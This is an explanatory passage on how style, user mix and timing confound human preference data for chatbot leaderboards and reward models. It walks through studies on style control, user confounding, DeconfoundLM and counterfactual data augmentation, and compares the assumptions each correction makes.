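Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether adjusting for style brings a ranking closer to measures of capability. They used votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. In the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning when they controlled only for formatting, and 11% higher odds when they also controlled for length and language. Varied vocabulary, which Arena's 2024 style control omits, was associated with 17% higher odds.

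The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Switching on the live site's own style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Adjusting for style did not improve the ranking's agreement with capability tests, although it should have if style were mostly superficial. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The change from adjusting for formatting could easily be due to chance, and the 38 models include neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the raw ranking is better, but it also doesn't support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures capability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

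Their data also suggest that bold text matters most at first glance. Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several, while the figure for vocabulary barely changed. However, users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

The effect of length also varies with how long the answers are. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 45% higher odds of being preferred among short answers and 6% higher odds among long ones. A single length coefficient will therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

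### Users who ask different questions

A reward model can also treat a preference of some users as a quality of the text. Suppose professionals write 90% of a chatbot's coding questions, and 80% of them prefer a terse answer to a detailed one. Beginners write the other 10%, and 30% of them prefer the terse answer. Terse answers then win 75% of the logged comparisons, a reward gap of 1.10. If the company later opens the chatbot to schools and beginners write half of the coding questions, terse answers should win only 55% of comparisons, a gap of 0.20. Every label was sincere, but the reward model learned that coding questions call for terse answers, when mostly professionals wanted them.

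Confounding by user occurs when people who ask different kinds of questions also prefer different kinds of answers, as with doctors who ask specialised questions and also like jargon. If a company records how experienced its users are, it can correct for this by weighting more and less experienced users to match their new shares. Without that record, it can't tell which preferences belong to which group.

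Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such confounding harms a reward model. They used Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. An extended version of the data labels which response in every pair is more helpful and which is more harmless, so they could vary how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%.

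All the reward models received the rater's goal as an input. The basic model simply added it to the text's numerical representation. An "adversarial" model had a separate output for each goal, plus a network that tried to guess the goal from the model's internal representation of the text. Training penalised representations that made the guess easy, which discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. The accuracies on new pairs were:

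| Goal matches prompt in training | Basic, matched pairs | Basic, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As confounding increased, both models got better on matched pairs and worse on mismatched ones. A team that tested only on data like its training log would see an improvement. The adversarial model helped as long as some mismatched pairs remained in the training data. When none remained, it did slightly worse than the basic model and little better than chance, because positivity had failed, since no rater who prioritized harmlessness had judged an ordinary request for help. Real logs rarely record users' goals, so these results are probably optimistic.

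### Clicks that depend on the day

Time and topic can confound feedback in the same way. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studies answers from Academia Stack Exchange, where Monday posts get higher scores than Friday posts. Page views follow the same weekly pattern, which suggests that traffic explains much of the difference.

Loghmani added the words "Happy Monday!" to every answer posted on a Monday and trained language models on the result. After ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates the answers, 13.7% of the model's outputs contained "Happy", close to the one in seven expected. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, the figure was 21.2%. The second model had learned to favour the phrase, even though its presence depended only on the day an answer was posted.

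Comparisons remove this kind of confounding if both options share the same conditions. If Monday adds five votes to every answer, the difference in votes between two answers posted that day is unaffected. The Stack Exchange pairs didn't share the same conditions, because people answered the same question on different days.

The news site Upworthy tested alternative headlines against each other. A model trained on those tests predicted the better headline with an AUC of 0.82. A model trained on the click rates of single headlines, as if no tests had taken place, reached 0.74. Confounding may explain part of the gap, but the second model also had only about 26% as many headlines to train on.

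Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder contributes to each outcome and subtracts it before training. To test it, Loghmani simulated the success of sports headlines as

success = sentiment + 0.1 · popularity of the team + noise

so that an ideal model would write positive headlines. In an easy version, popularity was unrelated to sentiment. In a harder one, popularity fell by 10.5 for each extra point of sentiment, as if bad news drew crowds. An extra point of sentiment then changed success by 1 − 0.1 · 10.5 = −0.05 on average, so the raw outcomes contained almost no sign that positive headlines were better. The average sentiment of the headlines after training was:

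| Training signal | Easy version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment with noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Observed success | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed success, with popularity as an input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |

The untrained model scored 0.450. Giving the reward model the popularity figure was nearly enough in the easy version but not in the harder one, where popularity and sentiment were correlated. DeconfoundLM separated them with an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by shifting the confounder. A later abstract of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN and other baselines in this kind of setting.

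Researchers can build a valid instrument into a simulation, but a company has to find one and argue that it is valid. The method also corrects only for recorded confounders. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, by Le, Nguyen and colleagues, proposes an adjustment for topic, style and user objectives that has the same limitation.

### Editing one feature at a time

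In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) experimentally varied the length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness of responses while leaving their content alone. GPT-4o rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

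The four reward models tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations on average. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. The reported agreement implies that all three people agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority.

The human choices help show which influences are biases. People preferred the longer rewrite in only 34% of the pairs with a majority, while the reward models preferred it in 60%. Length without added content therefore seems to put readers off, which makes it more likely that long answers win on leaderboards partly because of their content. But the participants had to justify their choices in writing, and casual voters may be more easily impressed by length.

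By contrast, people and reward models both preferred the more structured version about 90% of the time. For these short questions, a control that removed all of formatting's effect would have removed a preference that people hold even when the content is the same.

The reward models' training data may explain some of their behavior. In training pairs where only one response contained jargon, that response was the chosen one 54% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose the jargon version 21% of the time, while the reward models chose it 48% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's preferences.

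Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, or training on edited counterexamples. They took comparisons in which neither response had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

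| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the first two improvements are clearly larger than chance, and for vagueness the human judges were the researchers themselves. The increases for structure and sycophancy are small but make sense, because the feature appears in the losing response of every counterexample, which teaches the reward model to penalize it rather than ignore it. That is a mistake when people like the feature, as they did with structure. Adding the feature to the winning response equally often would teach the model to ignore it, though even ignoring structure would be an overcorrection.

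### What each correction assumes

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression adjustment | An ordinary log with the features measured | Nothing unrecorded links style to quality, and the effect has the assumed form |
| Counterexample data | A program that edits responses | Each edit changes only one feature, and the new label is right |
| Randomised display | Control over what users see | The versions differ only in the feature, and participants resemble the target population |

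Regression adjustment takes little compute, but its main assumption is doubtful for length, since useful content makes a response longer. Counterexamples don't need that assumption, but a person must decide which features shouldn't matter. If that decision is wrong, more training data will make the reward model worse.

Randomised display requires the fewest assumptions about users, because the software sets the probability that a user sees a given version (the propensity). *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design in which two models answer each prompt and the user sees and rates one answer, chosen at random. This design can measure which model people rate higher, but not how much of the difference is due to length, because the answers also differ in content.

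To isolate a feature's effect, the software has to randomise that feature alone. Loading time is easy to randomise by adding a random delay, and the software can display the same text with or without formatting. Length is harder because the text has to be edited, and the comparison then assumes that the edit preserved the content. To address confounding by user, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to people at random. This breaks the link between who asks a question and who judges the answers, but people then judge answers to questions they might never have asked.

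A small experiment could improve the correction of a much larger log. In the example of models X and Y, the length effect estimated from the log was 0.2 per 100 tokens. If randomly adding padding in a few thousand comparisons raised the score by only 0.05 per 100 tokens, the analyst would subtract 0.05 and leave the other 0.15 in the reward. If padding lowered the score, as the human choices in the rewriting experiment suggest it might, subtracting the whole length effect would correct the reward in the wrong direction.
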